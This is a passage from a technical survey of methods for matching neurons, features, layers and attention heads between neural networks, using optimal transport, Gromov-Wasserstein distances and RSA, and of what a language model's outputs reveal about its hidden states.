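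Khosla and Williams used this sensitivity to test whether separately trained networks develop similar individual neurons. They rotated one network's activations by a gradually increasing amount and recomputed the average correlation between matched neurons. The correlation fell steadily in both early and late layers of convolutional image classifiers, whereas it should have stayed the same on average if each network's axes were arbitrary. It also fell when the two networks had different architectures or training sets. One possible reason is that these networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions in activation space.

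The result shows that matched neurons are, on average, more alike than they would be on arbitrary axes, but any particular neuron may still have no good partner.

### Leaving some neurons unmatched

A full transport plan has to match such a neuron anyway. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, fix only the total weight s that the plan matches:

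Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/N,  Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/N′,  Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ = s.

At s = 1 this is the ordinary soft match. A smaller s lets the plan drop matches with a high transport cost. Minimizing that cost cannot determine s, because the cost is zero when nothing is matched. Kapoor and colleagues therefore compute the cost for many values of s and choose the value where the curve of cost against s bends most sharply. They say it is unclear how widely this rule works.

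In one simulation, two networks shared 100 true pairs of neurons, and noise neurons brought their totals to 120 and 190. The true pairs could carry at most 100/190 of the weight, or 53%. The rule gave 47%, which removed the noise but also about a tenth of the weight the true pairs could have carried.

A second simulation tested which of two networks had more in common with a reference network of 100 neurons. The first contained all 100 plus 60 noise neurons, and the second contained 80 of them plus 20 others. Partial matching gave the first network the higher score (0.715 versus 0.645). Full matching wrongly favoured the second (0.415 versus 0.339) because it had to match the noise neurons too.

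Kapoor and colleagues also matched neurons between two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from different starting weights. For each neuron, they generated the image that activates it most. The images were nearly identical for pairs sampled from the best-matched tenth of the neurons and clearly different for pairs from the worst-matched tenth. The matching did not use these images, so this is some evidence that the good matches are real.

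The evidence from brain scans is more mixed. The researchers pooled the voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) from two visual areas, matched them between two people, and measured the share of matches that stayed within the same area. Partial matching raised this share by at most one percentage point for 10 of the 15 pairs of areas. The largest gain, from 83% to 97%, required discarding 58% of the voxels. For 8 of the 15 pairs, removing voxels with unreliable responses beforehand worked better than partial matching.

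### Activation costs and weight costs

A researcher without suitable inputs can try to match neurons by their weights instead. Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, compared the two approaches as ways of averaging two trained networks into one. Averaging weight by weight fails if neuron 12 does different jobs in the two networks, so they first matched the neurons in each layer. They tried two costs:

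- **Activation cost:** the distance between two neurons' responses to the same inputs, measured before the nonlinear function.
- **Weight cost:** the distance between the two neurons' lists of incoming weights.

The entries in a list of incoming weights refer to neurons in the previous layer, which also have an arbitrary order. The input and output layers do have the same order in both networks, so the algorithm starts at the input and works upwards. At each layer, it

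1. uses the previous layer's transport plan to put the first network's incoming weights in the second network's order,
2. computes a transport plan between the neurons of the current layer, and
3. reorders the first network's neurons by this plan and averages the two sets of weights.

If the plan splits a neuron's weight, the reordering blends several neurons. A mistake in one layer also affects the weight costs in every later layer. Singh and Jaggi note that matching all layers jointly would be ideal but would take far too much computation.

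The two costs have a simple relationship if the previous layer is already matched perfectly. Both neurons then receive the same list of activations h. If their incoming weights are w and v and there are no bias terms, the mean squared difference between their responses is

E[(w·h − v·h)²] = (w − v)ᵀ Σ (w − v), where Σ = E[h hᵀ].

Neurons with equal weights always have equal responses. If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the two costs are proportional and give the same match. Otherwise, weight differences that affect the response to typical inputs count more in the activation cost, and the two costs can give different matches.

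Suppose two neurons in the previous layer always have the same activation. A neuron with incoming weights (1, 0) then responds exactly like one with weights (0, 1). But the (1, 0) neuron is closer in weights to a (1.5, 0) neuron, which responds 50% more strongly. Matching with the activation cost therefore pairs it with the (0, 1) neuron, while matching with the weight cost pairs it with the (1.5, 0) neuron.

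Singh and Jaggi found that fused networks performed about equally well whether the neurons were matched by activations or by weights. The two methods may still have produced different matches, since different matches can be equally useful for averaging.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, an image dataset on which random guessing is right 10% of the time. In each column, the two original networks differed only in their starting weights.

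| Accuracy (%) | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 90.3 and 90.5 | 93.1 and 93.2 |
| Average without matching | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Average after matching | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Average without matching, then retrained | 90.4 | 93.5 |
| Average after matching, then retrained | 90.7 | 93.8 |

This tests the match by how the neurons function in a working network, which a transport cost cannot measure. An accuracy of 86% would be very unlikely if most of the important neurons had the wrong partners. The scores after retraining are much weaker evidence about the match, because retraining also restores accuracy when the networks are averaged without matching.

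Low accuracy after averaging is only weak evidence against a match, although high accuracy is good evidence for one. ResNet18 lost 16 percentage points, perhaps because the layer-by-layer search found a poor match or because no good match exists. *Model Merging* (2026) adds that averaging can fail even after a good alignment, because the two networks' activation statistics differ.

Git Re-Basin, a 2022 method by Ainsworth and colleagues, replaced the single upward pass with a search for the reordering that gives the largest overlap between weights across all layers. It uses outgoing as well as incoming weights, so the match also reflects how a neuron affects the next layer. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adapts this to transformers, where each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The two models may use different axes for this stream,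 so the method looks for an orthogonal map O as well as a match Π of the neurons, by maximising

⟨W_in, Π W′_in Oᵀ⟩ + ⟨W_out, O W′_out Πᵀ⟩.

Here W_in and W_out are the incoming and outgoing weights in the first model, W′_in and W′_out are those in the second, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The problem is NP-hard, so the method improves one layer's match at a time and holds the others fixed. Transport provides an exact solution for a single layer with known costs, but not for this problem.

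Other papers go beyond pairs of networks with the same architecture. *Transport and Merge* (2026) uses entropic transport to merge language models with different architectures. It treats both the rows and the columns of a weight matrix as neurons, so each matrix gives two sets of points to match. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) matches neurons in different layers of one model by the correlation of their activations, then merges the layers to save space.

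### Features from sparse autoencoders

Suvorikova and colleagues weight each latent of a sparse autoencoder by its energy (its mean squared activation) and relate the splitting of a latent to activation similarity. In the earlier example, 70% of a latent's energy goes to one part and 30% to the other. If the two parts are never active together, the activation similarity between the original latent and each part is the square root of that part's share of the energy, or 0.84 and 0.55. Accepting only pairs with a similarity above 0.7 would miss the smaller part, even though the split is perfect and the transport plan records it.

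Suvorikova and colleagues also analyse absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one. For example, one autoencoder might have separate latents for "animal" and "dog". Another might switch off its "animal" latent whenever a dog appears and represent both properties with its "dog" latent. Let a be the first "animal" latent's share of its autoencoder's total energy, and let φ be the fraction of that share that the second "dog" latent absorbs. If the activations of "animal" and "dog" are proportional wherever both are active, the lowest-cost plan is

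| | Second "animal" latent | Second "dog" latent |
|---|---|---|
| First "animal" latent | (1 − φ)a | φa |
| First "dog" latent | 0 | 1 − a |

The first row therefore shows how much "dog" has absorbed. This assumes that each autoencoder has only these two latents. In a full dictionary, the weight of a latent with no real counterpart must still go to latents in the other dictionary. One safeguard is to report how much of each latent's weight goes to partners above a chosen similarity.

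The measured shares also depend on the texts used to compute them. The same texts determine both the latents' energies and the costs between them, so the errors in the two are related. Suvorikova and colleagues derive confidence intervals that account for this. The intervals treat the two autoencoders as fixed, so they do not cover how much retraining an autoencoder from a new random start would change the shares.

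*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai) compares features from different layers by describing each feature through the tokens that activate it most. For example, to compare a feature from layer 5 with one from layer 10, the method can take the top tokens for each and look up the hidden states of all these tokens in layer 10. Each feature becomes a cloud of weighted points in the same space, and the Wasserstein cost between the clouds measures how different the features are.

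Cao, Do and Thai use optimal transport to measure the distance between two features at a time, then match each feature to its nearest counterpart. No marginal constraints apply to the matching, so several features can match the same one. They report more accurate matches than methods that compare the features' directions or ask a language model to judge. They also prove that the nearest feature in a sample would still be nearest with unlimited data if the second-nearest is farther away by more than twice the largest error in the estimated distances.

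As with activation similarity, two features can match perfectly by this distance and still affect the model differently. Measuring their effects requires an intervention, such as removing each feature in turn.

### Matching whole layers

The usual way to match layers is to pair each layer of one network with the most similar layer of the other. Several layers may then choose the same partner, while others remain unused. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla propose to match the layers and their neurons together. Their method, MOT, solves two kinds of transport problem:

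1. For every pair of layers, it computes a soft match between their neurons. The cost C_ℓm of this match measures how different layers ℓ and m are.
2. It then treats the layers as points and finds the transport plan that minimises Σ P_ℓm C_ℓm. Each of the L layers in one network has weight 1/L, and each of the M layers in the other has weight 1/M.

If the networks have the same number of layers, an optimal plan matches the layers one to one. Otherwise, a layer in the shallower network can spread its mass over several layers in the deeper one.

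Shah and Khosla tested a transport plan by using it to predict each neuron's responses in one network from the responses in the other. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out data.

| Method | Language models (6 pairs) | Brain scans (6 pairs) | Vision models (10 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOT | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| MOT with the layer matches shuffled | 0.47 | 0.12 | |
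| MOT with only each layer's top partner | 0.44 | 0.21 | |
| Best partner for each layer separately | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| MOT with rotation | | | 0.70 |
| Best partner separately, with rotation | | | 0.45 |

In all six pairs of language models from the Llama and Qwen families, MOT scored higher than choosing partners separately. It also matched early layers with early ones and late layers with late ones. But its score hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the layer matches, which still let MOT combine several layers for each prediction. Keeping only the top partner lowered the score more than shuffling did. Most of MOT's advantage therefore seems to come from combining layers, so its higher score is weak evidence that it found the right matches.

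The brain data provide a better test because the correct match is known. Shah and Khosla treated seven visual regions as layers and voxels as neurons, and matched the regions between people who had seen the same 1,000 images. MOT consistently matched each region to its counterpart in the other person, and shuffling these matches nearly halved the score. Choosing each region's match separately gave equally good predictions but did not recover the correct regions, so accurate prediction does not guarantee a correct match. The marginal constraints helped here by preventing several regions from sharing one partner.

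On vision transformers, plain MOT beat the separate choice in only five of ten pairs. The residual stream of a transformer has no preferred axes, so its individual coordinates may have no counterparts in another model. Letting MOT rotate the activations before matching nearly doubled its average score and made the match between layers clearer, but the matched units are then no longer the original coordinates. Rotation took too much computation to use on the language models, so their scores may understate how similar those models are.

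Shah and Khosla also added a third level that matches stages of training. It matched 154 saved versions of one small Pythia language model to those of another, trained from a different random start, in roughly the order of training.

### GW distances between layers of one network

In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) used GW to look for groups of layers that do similar work. They ran a set of inputs through a network, computed the distances between the inputs' representations in each layer, and then computed the GW distance between each pair of layers. GW suits layers of different widths, but it ignores the known pairing of the inputs, so a low GW distance can come from a plan that matches different inputs to each other. Comparing that distance with the value of the GW objective for the true pairing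 would reveal such cases.

The researchers first tested the method on a small transformer whose three blocks were trained one after another to compute three steps of modular arithmetic. They compared 93 internal representations with the correct answer to each step. In Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance, the first answer was closest to the output of the first block, and the second answer was closest to the output of the second. For the third answer, nine representations were about equally close, including the outputs of the second and third blocks.

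They then studied BERT, a language model with 12 blocks, on judging whether Yelp reviews were positive. Before training on this task, all its blocks were similar by GW distance. Afterwards, a clustering algorithm divided them into blocks 1 to 8 and blocks 9 to 12. This fits earlier findings that such training changes the later blocks most. CKA, a simpler score that uses the known pairing, showed a similar division with more variation inside each group, so GW added little here.

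In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) compared GW and CKA in a pilot study of three language models. They ran 256 passages through each model, divided the distances in each layer by their mean, and computed both measures for every pair of layers. Since GW measures difference and CKA measures similarity, perfect agreement would give a rank correlation of −1.

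| Rank correlation between | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW and CKA | −0.86 | −0.68 | −0.47 |
| GW and number of layers apart | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| CKA and number of layers apart | −0.48 | −0.89 | −0.82 |

By both measures, layers become less alike as they get further apart, but the measures' agreement on particular pairs of layers ranges from strong to moderate. Some disagreement is likely because only CKA uses the known pairing of the passages. The GW solver may also have stopped at local minima.

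High similarity between layers does not by itself show that they learned similar functions. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so neighbouring layers share much of their content whatever they compute. Gahtan and colleagues found that overall similarity between layers was high in models with random weights, much as it was in trained ones. A researcher who uses GW to group layers should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and look for groups that appear only after training, as the groups in BERT did.

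## Weights and activity within one transformer

Li and colleagues built the closest AI counterpart to the two brain graphs, a pair of language-model graphs whose nodes are attention heads.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Every layer adds its output for each token to a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads, and each head uses four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine which tokens the head takes information from. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it takes from them and adds to the stream. A head can influence another head only by changing the stream that a later layer takes as input.

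### How Li and colleagues build the graphs

**Structural connectivity.** For each head, let O = W_V W_Oᅠand R = W_Q W_Kᵀ. O describes what the head adds to the stream, and R describes how it chooses tokens. The link from an earlier head A to a later head B has strength

‖O_A R_B‖ + ‖O_A R_Bᵀ‖ + ‖O_A O_B‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The terms measure how strongly A's output can affect B's queries, keys and values. If A writes only to directions of the stream that B does not read, all of them are zero. The formula does not adjust for the size of the matrices, so a head with large weights tends to have strong links to everything after it. It also measures only capacity, and the model may not use a strong link on a particular text.

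**Functional connectivity.** At each token, each head adds a vector to the stream. Li and colleagues record the length of this vector over a large sample of text and correlate the lengths for every two heads. Two heads that are active on the same tokens therefore have a high correlation even if they add opposite vectors. Heads in the same layer also read the same stream, which makes their activity rise and fall together. To reduce this effect, they first remove the part of each head's signal that the length of the stream predicts. Heads in the same layer remain strongly correlated after this correction.

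### Groups, known circuits and depth

Llama-3.1-8B can be used to test the graphs because some of its heads share weights. The 32 heads in each layer form eight groups of four. Heads in a group share key and value matrices, but each has its own query and output matrices. Before collecting any Llama data, Li and colleagues predicted that both graphs would reflect these groups.

The prediction held. Within a layer, the average size of the correlation between two heads' activity was 0.360 for heads in the same group and 0.176 for heads in different groups. This was not guaranteed, since heads with different queries can attend to different tokens. An algorithm that divides the activity graph into communities also placed an average of 79.5% of a group's heads in one community, compared with 68.5% after the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer. The difference, 3.2 heads out of four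 instead of 2.7, is small but far too large to be due to chance.

In GPT-2 Small, Li and colleagues compared the communities with a known circuit of 26 heads that helps the model work out which of two named people a sentence refers to. Earlier researchers had assigned these heads to seven roles by altering their activity. The communities matched the roles with a normalised mutual information of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Shuffling the roles gave about 0.17, and a copy of the model with random weights gave 0.05. The activity graph therefore contains some information about what heads do, even though they computed it from general text rather than the task that defines the circuit.

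The two graphs agree much less with each other. Li and colleagues correlate the structural and functional strengths of all links from an earlier layer to a later one:

- In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation is 0.075 overall. It falls from 0.173 in the first third of the layers to 0.104 in the middle third and 0.011 in the last.
- In Pythia-160M, it is 0.00 overall, but falls from 0.40 in the first third to −0.07 in the last.
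- In GPT-2 Small, it is −0.03 overall and 0.20 in both the middle and last thirds.

A correlation of 0.075 means that the weights explain about 0.6% of the variance in the activity links, and Pythia's 0.40 means they explain only 16%. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads, so the difference between their profiles must come mainly from training and smaller differences in design.

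### What activity graphs predict

The activity graph can be informative even if it correlates only weakly with the weights. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate graph for each text, with the neurons of one layer as nodes and their correlations as edges. The researchers trained simple probes to predict from each text's graph the model's perplexity on that text, a measure of prediction error. For three small models, these probes explained 85 to 91% of the variance in perplexity, while probes that used the activations themselves explained only 39 to 43%.

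Part of this advantage may come from the graph probe's larger input, since GPT-2's graph has about 590,000 entries for 768 neurons. But the probes still explained over 60% of the variance with only the strongest 1% of links.

Zheng and colleagues also zeroed the 1% of neurons with the strongest total links in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 45 to 70%, whereas disabling random neurons lowered it by less than 1%. Disabling the most active neurons also lowered accuracy substantially, but less than disabling the most strongly linked ones.

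Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect for sets of neurons that are active together. Disabling ten such sets in GPT-2, less than 2% of the neurons they studied, cut accuracy on a news classification task from 86% to 56%. Disabling a random 15% of neurons left accuracy at 85%. The sets differed greatly in importance. Disabling one set of 36 neurons alone lowered accuracy to 57%, while disabling another of 72 left it at 85%, so being active together is not enough to make neurons important for a task.

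Pruning, which removes parts of a network to save computation, provides weaker evidence. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues, 2026) starts from an activity graph of the output layer, compares the graph's main pattern on correct and incorrect answers, and removes the hidden units whose weights align least with the difference. On one image classifier, the method removed 70% of the parameters and recovered full accuracy after retraining only the output layer. On harder image tasks, accuracy fell by 4 to 20 percentage points, less than with the competing methods.

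For the language model BERT, the choice of neurons hardly mattered. Illeperuma and colleagues removed neurons from the feed-forward part of three of its 12 blocks and retrained the final classifier:

| Accuracy (%) | 70% of neurons removed | 90% of neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by the activity graph | 94.6 | 94.3 |
| Guided by the size of the weights | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| Random | 94.4 | 94.0 |

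The unpruned model scored 94.5%, so these neurons contributed little to the task and the test could not distinguish the methods well.

None of these studies matches the nodes of an activity graph to the nodes of a weight graph. Zheng and colleagues test what they call graph matching between models, but they match whole graphs that come from the same text, not individual neurons.

### Checking the conditions for GW

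No published study appears to have used GW transport to align the two graphs of attention heads. The checks below are calculations from the definitions and the figures Li and colleagues report.

**Direction.** Structural links run only from earlier layers to later ones, while functional links have no direction. Chowdhury and Mémoli's version of the theory allows directed graphs, but GW cannot use the direction when the other graph is symmetric. Let a and b be the structural links from head i to head k and back, and let x be the functional link between their partners. The GW cost then contains

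(a − x)² + (b − x)² = 2((a + b)/2 − x)² + (a − b)²/2.

The last term does not depend on the match, so GW finds the same best match as it would if a and b were both replaced by their average.

Averaging the link strengths in the two directions can discard all the useful information. Suppose three heads lie in successive layers, and each has a link of strength 1 to every later head. The link directions fully determine the order of the heads. After averaging, every pair of heads has a link of strength 1/2, so all six one-to-one matches have the same GW cost for any activity graph.

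**Links within a layer.** Two heads in the same layer have no structural link, but their activity is often strongly correlated. The correct match therefore pairs some of these missing links with some of the strongest functional links, which raises its transport cost.

As an extreme case, suppose a transformer has two layers of two heads. Averaged structural links have strength 1 between layers and 0 within them, functional links have the reverse, and both diagonals are zero. The correct match then has a GW cost of 0.75, the highest of any one-to-one match, while 16 of the 24 one-to-one matches have a cost of 0.25. The correlations that Li and colleagues report do not show this problem because they leave out pairs within a layer. In Llama, these make up only 3% of all pairs but include many of the strongest functional links.

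Correlations can be negative, and structural strengths have different units from correlations, but neither affects which one-to-one match is best. Multiplying one table by a positive number, or adding the same number to all its off-diagonal entries, changes the costs of the matches but not their ranking. The best one-to-one match is therefore the relabelling that gives the highest correlation between the two tables. In a solver with an entropy term, though, the units affect how much the plan spreads.

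**Distances.** Neither table is a metric, since a strong link means that two heads are close, and the links need not obey the triangle inequality. Mémoli's theorem about zero cost therefore does not apply directly. Chowdhury and Mémoli's theorem does apply, but it describes when the cost is exactly zero, and two tables with a correlation of 0.075 are far from that case.

One way to fix several of these problems is to list each head's links to and from all the others, then use the Euclidean distance between these lists. The distances in each graph are then symmetric and non-negative, and they obey the triangle inequality. Unlike EDT-PA, this method compares lists only within a graph, so it can be used without knowing which heads correspond. Heads in one layer would probably be close together in both graphs, because their lists of structural links are similar too, but that similarity creates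 a different problem.

### Heads that are almost interchangeable

Li and colleagues measured how similar the incoming structural links of two heads in one layer are. They reported the cosine similarity between the heads' lists of links for each part of the structural formula:

| Links into | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.981 | 0.958 |
| Keys | 0.997 | 0.958 |
| Values | 0.995 | 0.942 |

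The high cosines for keys and values within a group are expected because the heads share those matrices. If two lists have the same norm, a cosine of 0.997 means they differ by about 8% of that norm, so swapping the two heads would barely change these links. Even heads in different groups differ by only about 29%. Some of this resemblance arises because all the entries are positive and because a head with large weights has strong links to the whole of a later layer.

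Swapping two heads in a group is therefore close to a symmetry of the structural graph, at least for incoming links. Outgoing links may differ more, since each head has its own output matrix. Heads in the last layer have no outgoing links, so only their incoming links could distinguish them in the structural graph. Two heads with a cosine similarity near 1 may still differ in the overall strength of their links, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

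The activity graph cannot resolve this ambiguity by itself. Heads in the same group behave differently, with an average absolute correlation of only 0.360. But a swap that leaves the structural graph unchanged also leaves the GW cost of any match unchanged, however distinctive the functional links are. The identifiability theorem concerns data manifolds, not finite graphs of heads, but symmetry allows more than one optimal match here too.

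Llama has 256 such groups, each with 24 possible orders. If all the swaps were exact symmetries, every match would belong to a set of about 10³⁵³ matches with the same cost. Since the swaps are only approximate symmetries, the correct match may have a slightly lower cost than the others in its set, but small errors could easily give another match the lowest cost.

### Hiding the head labels

Because the correct pairing is known, a researcher can test directly whether GW finds it:

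1. Compute both graphs for one model, then shuffle the order of the heads in the activity graph and keep a record of the shuffle. Without this step, a solver that breaks ties by position could find the correct match by accident.
2. Convert each graph into distances between its own heads.
3. Run a GW solver from many random starts, keep the plan with the lowest cost, and turn it into a one-to-one match.
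4. Count how many heads return to themselves, to their own group and to their own layer.
5. Compare the GW cost of the computed match with that of the correct one.

The last step shows whether a poor match comes from the solver or from the graphs. The experiment would need little computation, since Li and colleagues built both Llama graphs and ran their tests in about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

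The share of heads that return to themselves needs the right baseline. For Llama, the expected values are

| What the method recovers | Heads that return to themselves |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
| Each head's layer, but not its group | 3.1% |
| Each head's group, but not its place within it | 25% |

A score of 25% could therefore mean that the method found everything except the order within groups. Counting how many items it returned to the correct group would show whether it did.

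Brain researchers use similar scores, including Osmanlıoğlu and colleagues in their work on structure and function. *Network alignment and similarity reveal atlas-based topological differences in structural connectomes* aligns the wiring of different people's brains and reports how often each region is matched to the same region in another brain. In one atlas, the rate was about 0.8 for a region on the right side but 0.4 for its counterpart on the left. Reporting this rate for each attention head over repeated runs would show whether the errors affect all heads or mainly those with near-duplicates.

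A theorem about random graphs suggests that the Llama experiment would be difficult. In *Settling the Sharp Reconstruction Thresholds of Random Graph Matching*, Wu, Xu and Yu (2021) study two graphs with n nodes whose link weights are Gaussian, have correlation ρ under the correct match, and are independent across different pairs of nodes. For large n, choosing the match with the highest correlation recovers every node if ρ² is even slightly above 4 log n / n. Slightly below that threshold, no method can recover even a small fixed share of the nodes, however much computation it uses.

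The table compares this limit with the correlations Li and colleagues report. The comparison for the thirds assumes that both heads of each pair lie in the same third.

| Graph | Heads | Reported correlation | Limit for recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | 1,024 | 0.075 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first third | about 340 | 0.173 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-160M, first third | 48 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
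| GPT-2 Small, last third | 48 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

All the correlations are below the limit. When the true correlation is this low, there are so many possible matches that some wrong ones are likely to fit better than the correct one by chance. By contrast, *Bisected graph matching improves automated pairing of bilaterally homologous neurons from connectomes* matched neurons on the left and right sides of worm and fly-larva nervous systems, using data in which the links between the two sides had correlations of at least 0.7.

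The limit is only a rough guide, especially for 48 heads, because the links in real head graphs are not independent. Patterns across depth could make it easier to assign heads to layers, but near-identical heads are harder to tell apart.

An easier version of the experiment would reveal each head's layer and hide only the order of heads within layers. The links within a layer would no longer favour wrong matches, and there would be far fewer possible matches. Wu and colleagues explain their limit by comparing the information in the links with the number of possible matches. The same comparison puts the correlation needed to recover nearly all heads at about 0.10 when the layers are known and 0.15 when they are not. The second figure is slightly below the 0.165 in the table because it uses the exact number of matches for 1,024 heads. Llama's 0.075 is still too low, and some of that correlation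 may reflect differences between layers, which would not help to order the heads within them.

Two controls would help explain a poor result. Aligning activity graphs from two separate samples of text would show whether the functional links are stable enough to identify a head. Repeating the experiment on GPT-2 Small, where every head has its own key and value matrices, would show how much of the difficulty comes from shared weights.

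## Hidden states and behaviour of the same model

Anyone can collect a language model's answers, but recording its hidden states requires access to the model itself. If the answers revealed the geometry of the hidden states, researchers could study the internal representations of private models. They can test how much the answers reveal by using open models, where both the answers and the hidden states are available.

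### Word choices and hidden states

Schiekiera and colleagues ran this test on eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used a forced-choice task, in which a model picks two of 16 nouns, and a free-association task, in which it sees one noun and names five associated words. They repeated the free-association task 126 times per noun. The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials and gave each noun about the same number of responses.

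In both tasks, two nouns count as similar if the model links them to the same words. The researchers used RSA, which needs no transport plan, to compare these similarities with the cosine similarities between the nouns' hidden states. The table gives averages over all models, all layers and four ways of presenting a noun to the model. It also includes three references that do not use the model's answers.

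| Similarities compared with a model's hidden states | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, a set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.43 means forced choices account for about 18% of the variance in the hidden-state similarities. Free association accounted for much less, although the answers came from the same models. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the task. In free association, a model can name any word, so two nouns rarely share many responses, whereas forced choice compares each noun with every other noun once. A poor match between answers and hidden states can therefore be due to the task used to collect the answers.

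Close neighbours agreed less than the overall correlation might suggest. Forced choices and hidden states shared 20% of each noun's five nearest neighbours, far above the 0.1% expected by chance but below the 51% shared by the hidden states of other models.

The researchers then tested whether a model's answers improve predictions of its hidden-state similarities when other models are already used as predictors. They tested this on similarities among 1,000 nouns left out of the fitting. FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states together explained 56.9% of the variance, and adding both kinds of answers raised this to 58.7%. Adding only free associations raised it by 0.2 percentage points and adding only forced choices by 2.2, so using both did no better than using forced choices alone.

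Averaging the hidden states of open models may therefore be a better way to estimate a private model's geometry than asking the private model 1.5 million forced-choice questions. This assumes that the private model resembles the open ones. The eight models in the study are close in size and design, and a much larger model might differ more.

The answers contain information about the particular model. A classifier given only a noun's forced-choice similarities to other nouns was right 99.96% of the time about which of the eight models had produced them. With free associations it was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But small, consistent differences in how the models answer would be enough to identify a model, even if they revealed little about its hidden states.

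The agreement between behaviour and hidden states also depends on the layer. When the prompt focused on the noun, forced choices agreed best with hidden states about 30% of the way through the network. When the researchers averaged each noun's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, agreement peaked at about 72%. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) reports that the hidden states for colours most resembled the human colour wheel in early-to-middle layers, and that the resemblance weakened towards the output.

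A small model's answers can be a poor guide to its hidden states. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used 2,539 word triplets in which people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. They compared the majority's choice with each model's stated answer and with the choice implied by cosine similarity between hidden states at the model's best layer.

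| Model | Hidden states agree with people | Answers agree with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Guessing would give 0.50. The hidden states and answers of Llama-3.2-1B must disagree on at least 30% of the sets, because one agrees with people that much more often than the other. The hidden states and answers of Llama-3.1-8B have equal scores, but they could still disagree on up to 36% of the sets if they differ from the human majority on different ones.

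### What exact probabilities determine

A word choice gives much less information than the model's full output, which is a probability for every possible next token. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies what these probabilities determine about the last hidden state, from which the model computes them.

Let f(x) be the last hidden state for input x, with m coordinates. The model also has an output vector g(y) for each token y, and the probability of y is

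p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_z exp(f(x)·g(z)),

where z runs over all tokens. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit. If we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix B and every output vector by the inverse transpose of B, all the logits stay the same. No test of the model's outputs can detect this change.

This is the only freedom in the hidden states if the model satisfies a diversity condition, according to the linear identifiability theorem, which Nielsen and colleagues adapt from earlier work. The condition requires m + 1 tokens whose output vectors, after subtracting one of them from the rest, point in m independent directions, and some m + 1 inputs whose hidden states do the same. Language models usually have tens of thousands of tokens and at most several thousand coordinates, so the token condition is easy to meet.

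To see why the theorem holds, suppose a second model, with hidden states f′ and output vectors g′, gives the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of y by that of a fixed token y₀ cancels the denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

Choose m tokens that satisfy the diversity condition, and let L and L′ be the matrices whose columns are the differences in brackets. The m equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Since L is invertible,

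f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The same matrix A works for every input. It keeps straight lines straight, so if a flat boundary separates true statements from false ones in one model, a flat boundary also separates them in the other. But it can change the distances, angles and nearest neighbours that GW and RSA compare.

The theorem does not cover earlier layers, including those a third of the way through the network, where Schiekiera and colleagues often found the best agreement with forced choices. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the theorem to earlier layers as an open problem.

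### When the probabilities are only close

Two separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the loss that language models minimise in training. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their hidden states are far from linearly related.

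Their proof constructs such a pair. Imagine a classifier with two coordinates, whose output vectors point from the origin like the spokes of a wheel. Each label has its own spoke, and the hidden states of images with that label lie near it. The second classifier is built as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels among the spokes.
2. Move each cluster of hidden states along with its label, keeping the length of each hidden state and its angle to the spoke.
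3. Lengthen all the spokes in both classifiers by the same factor.

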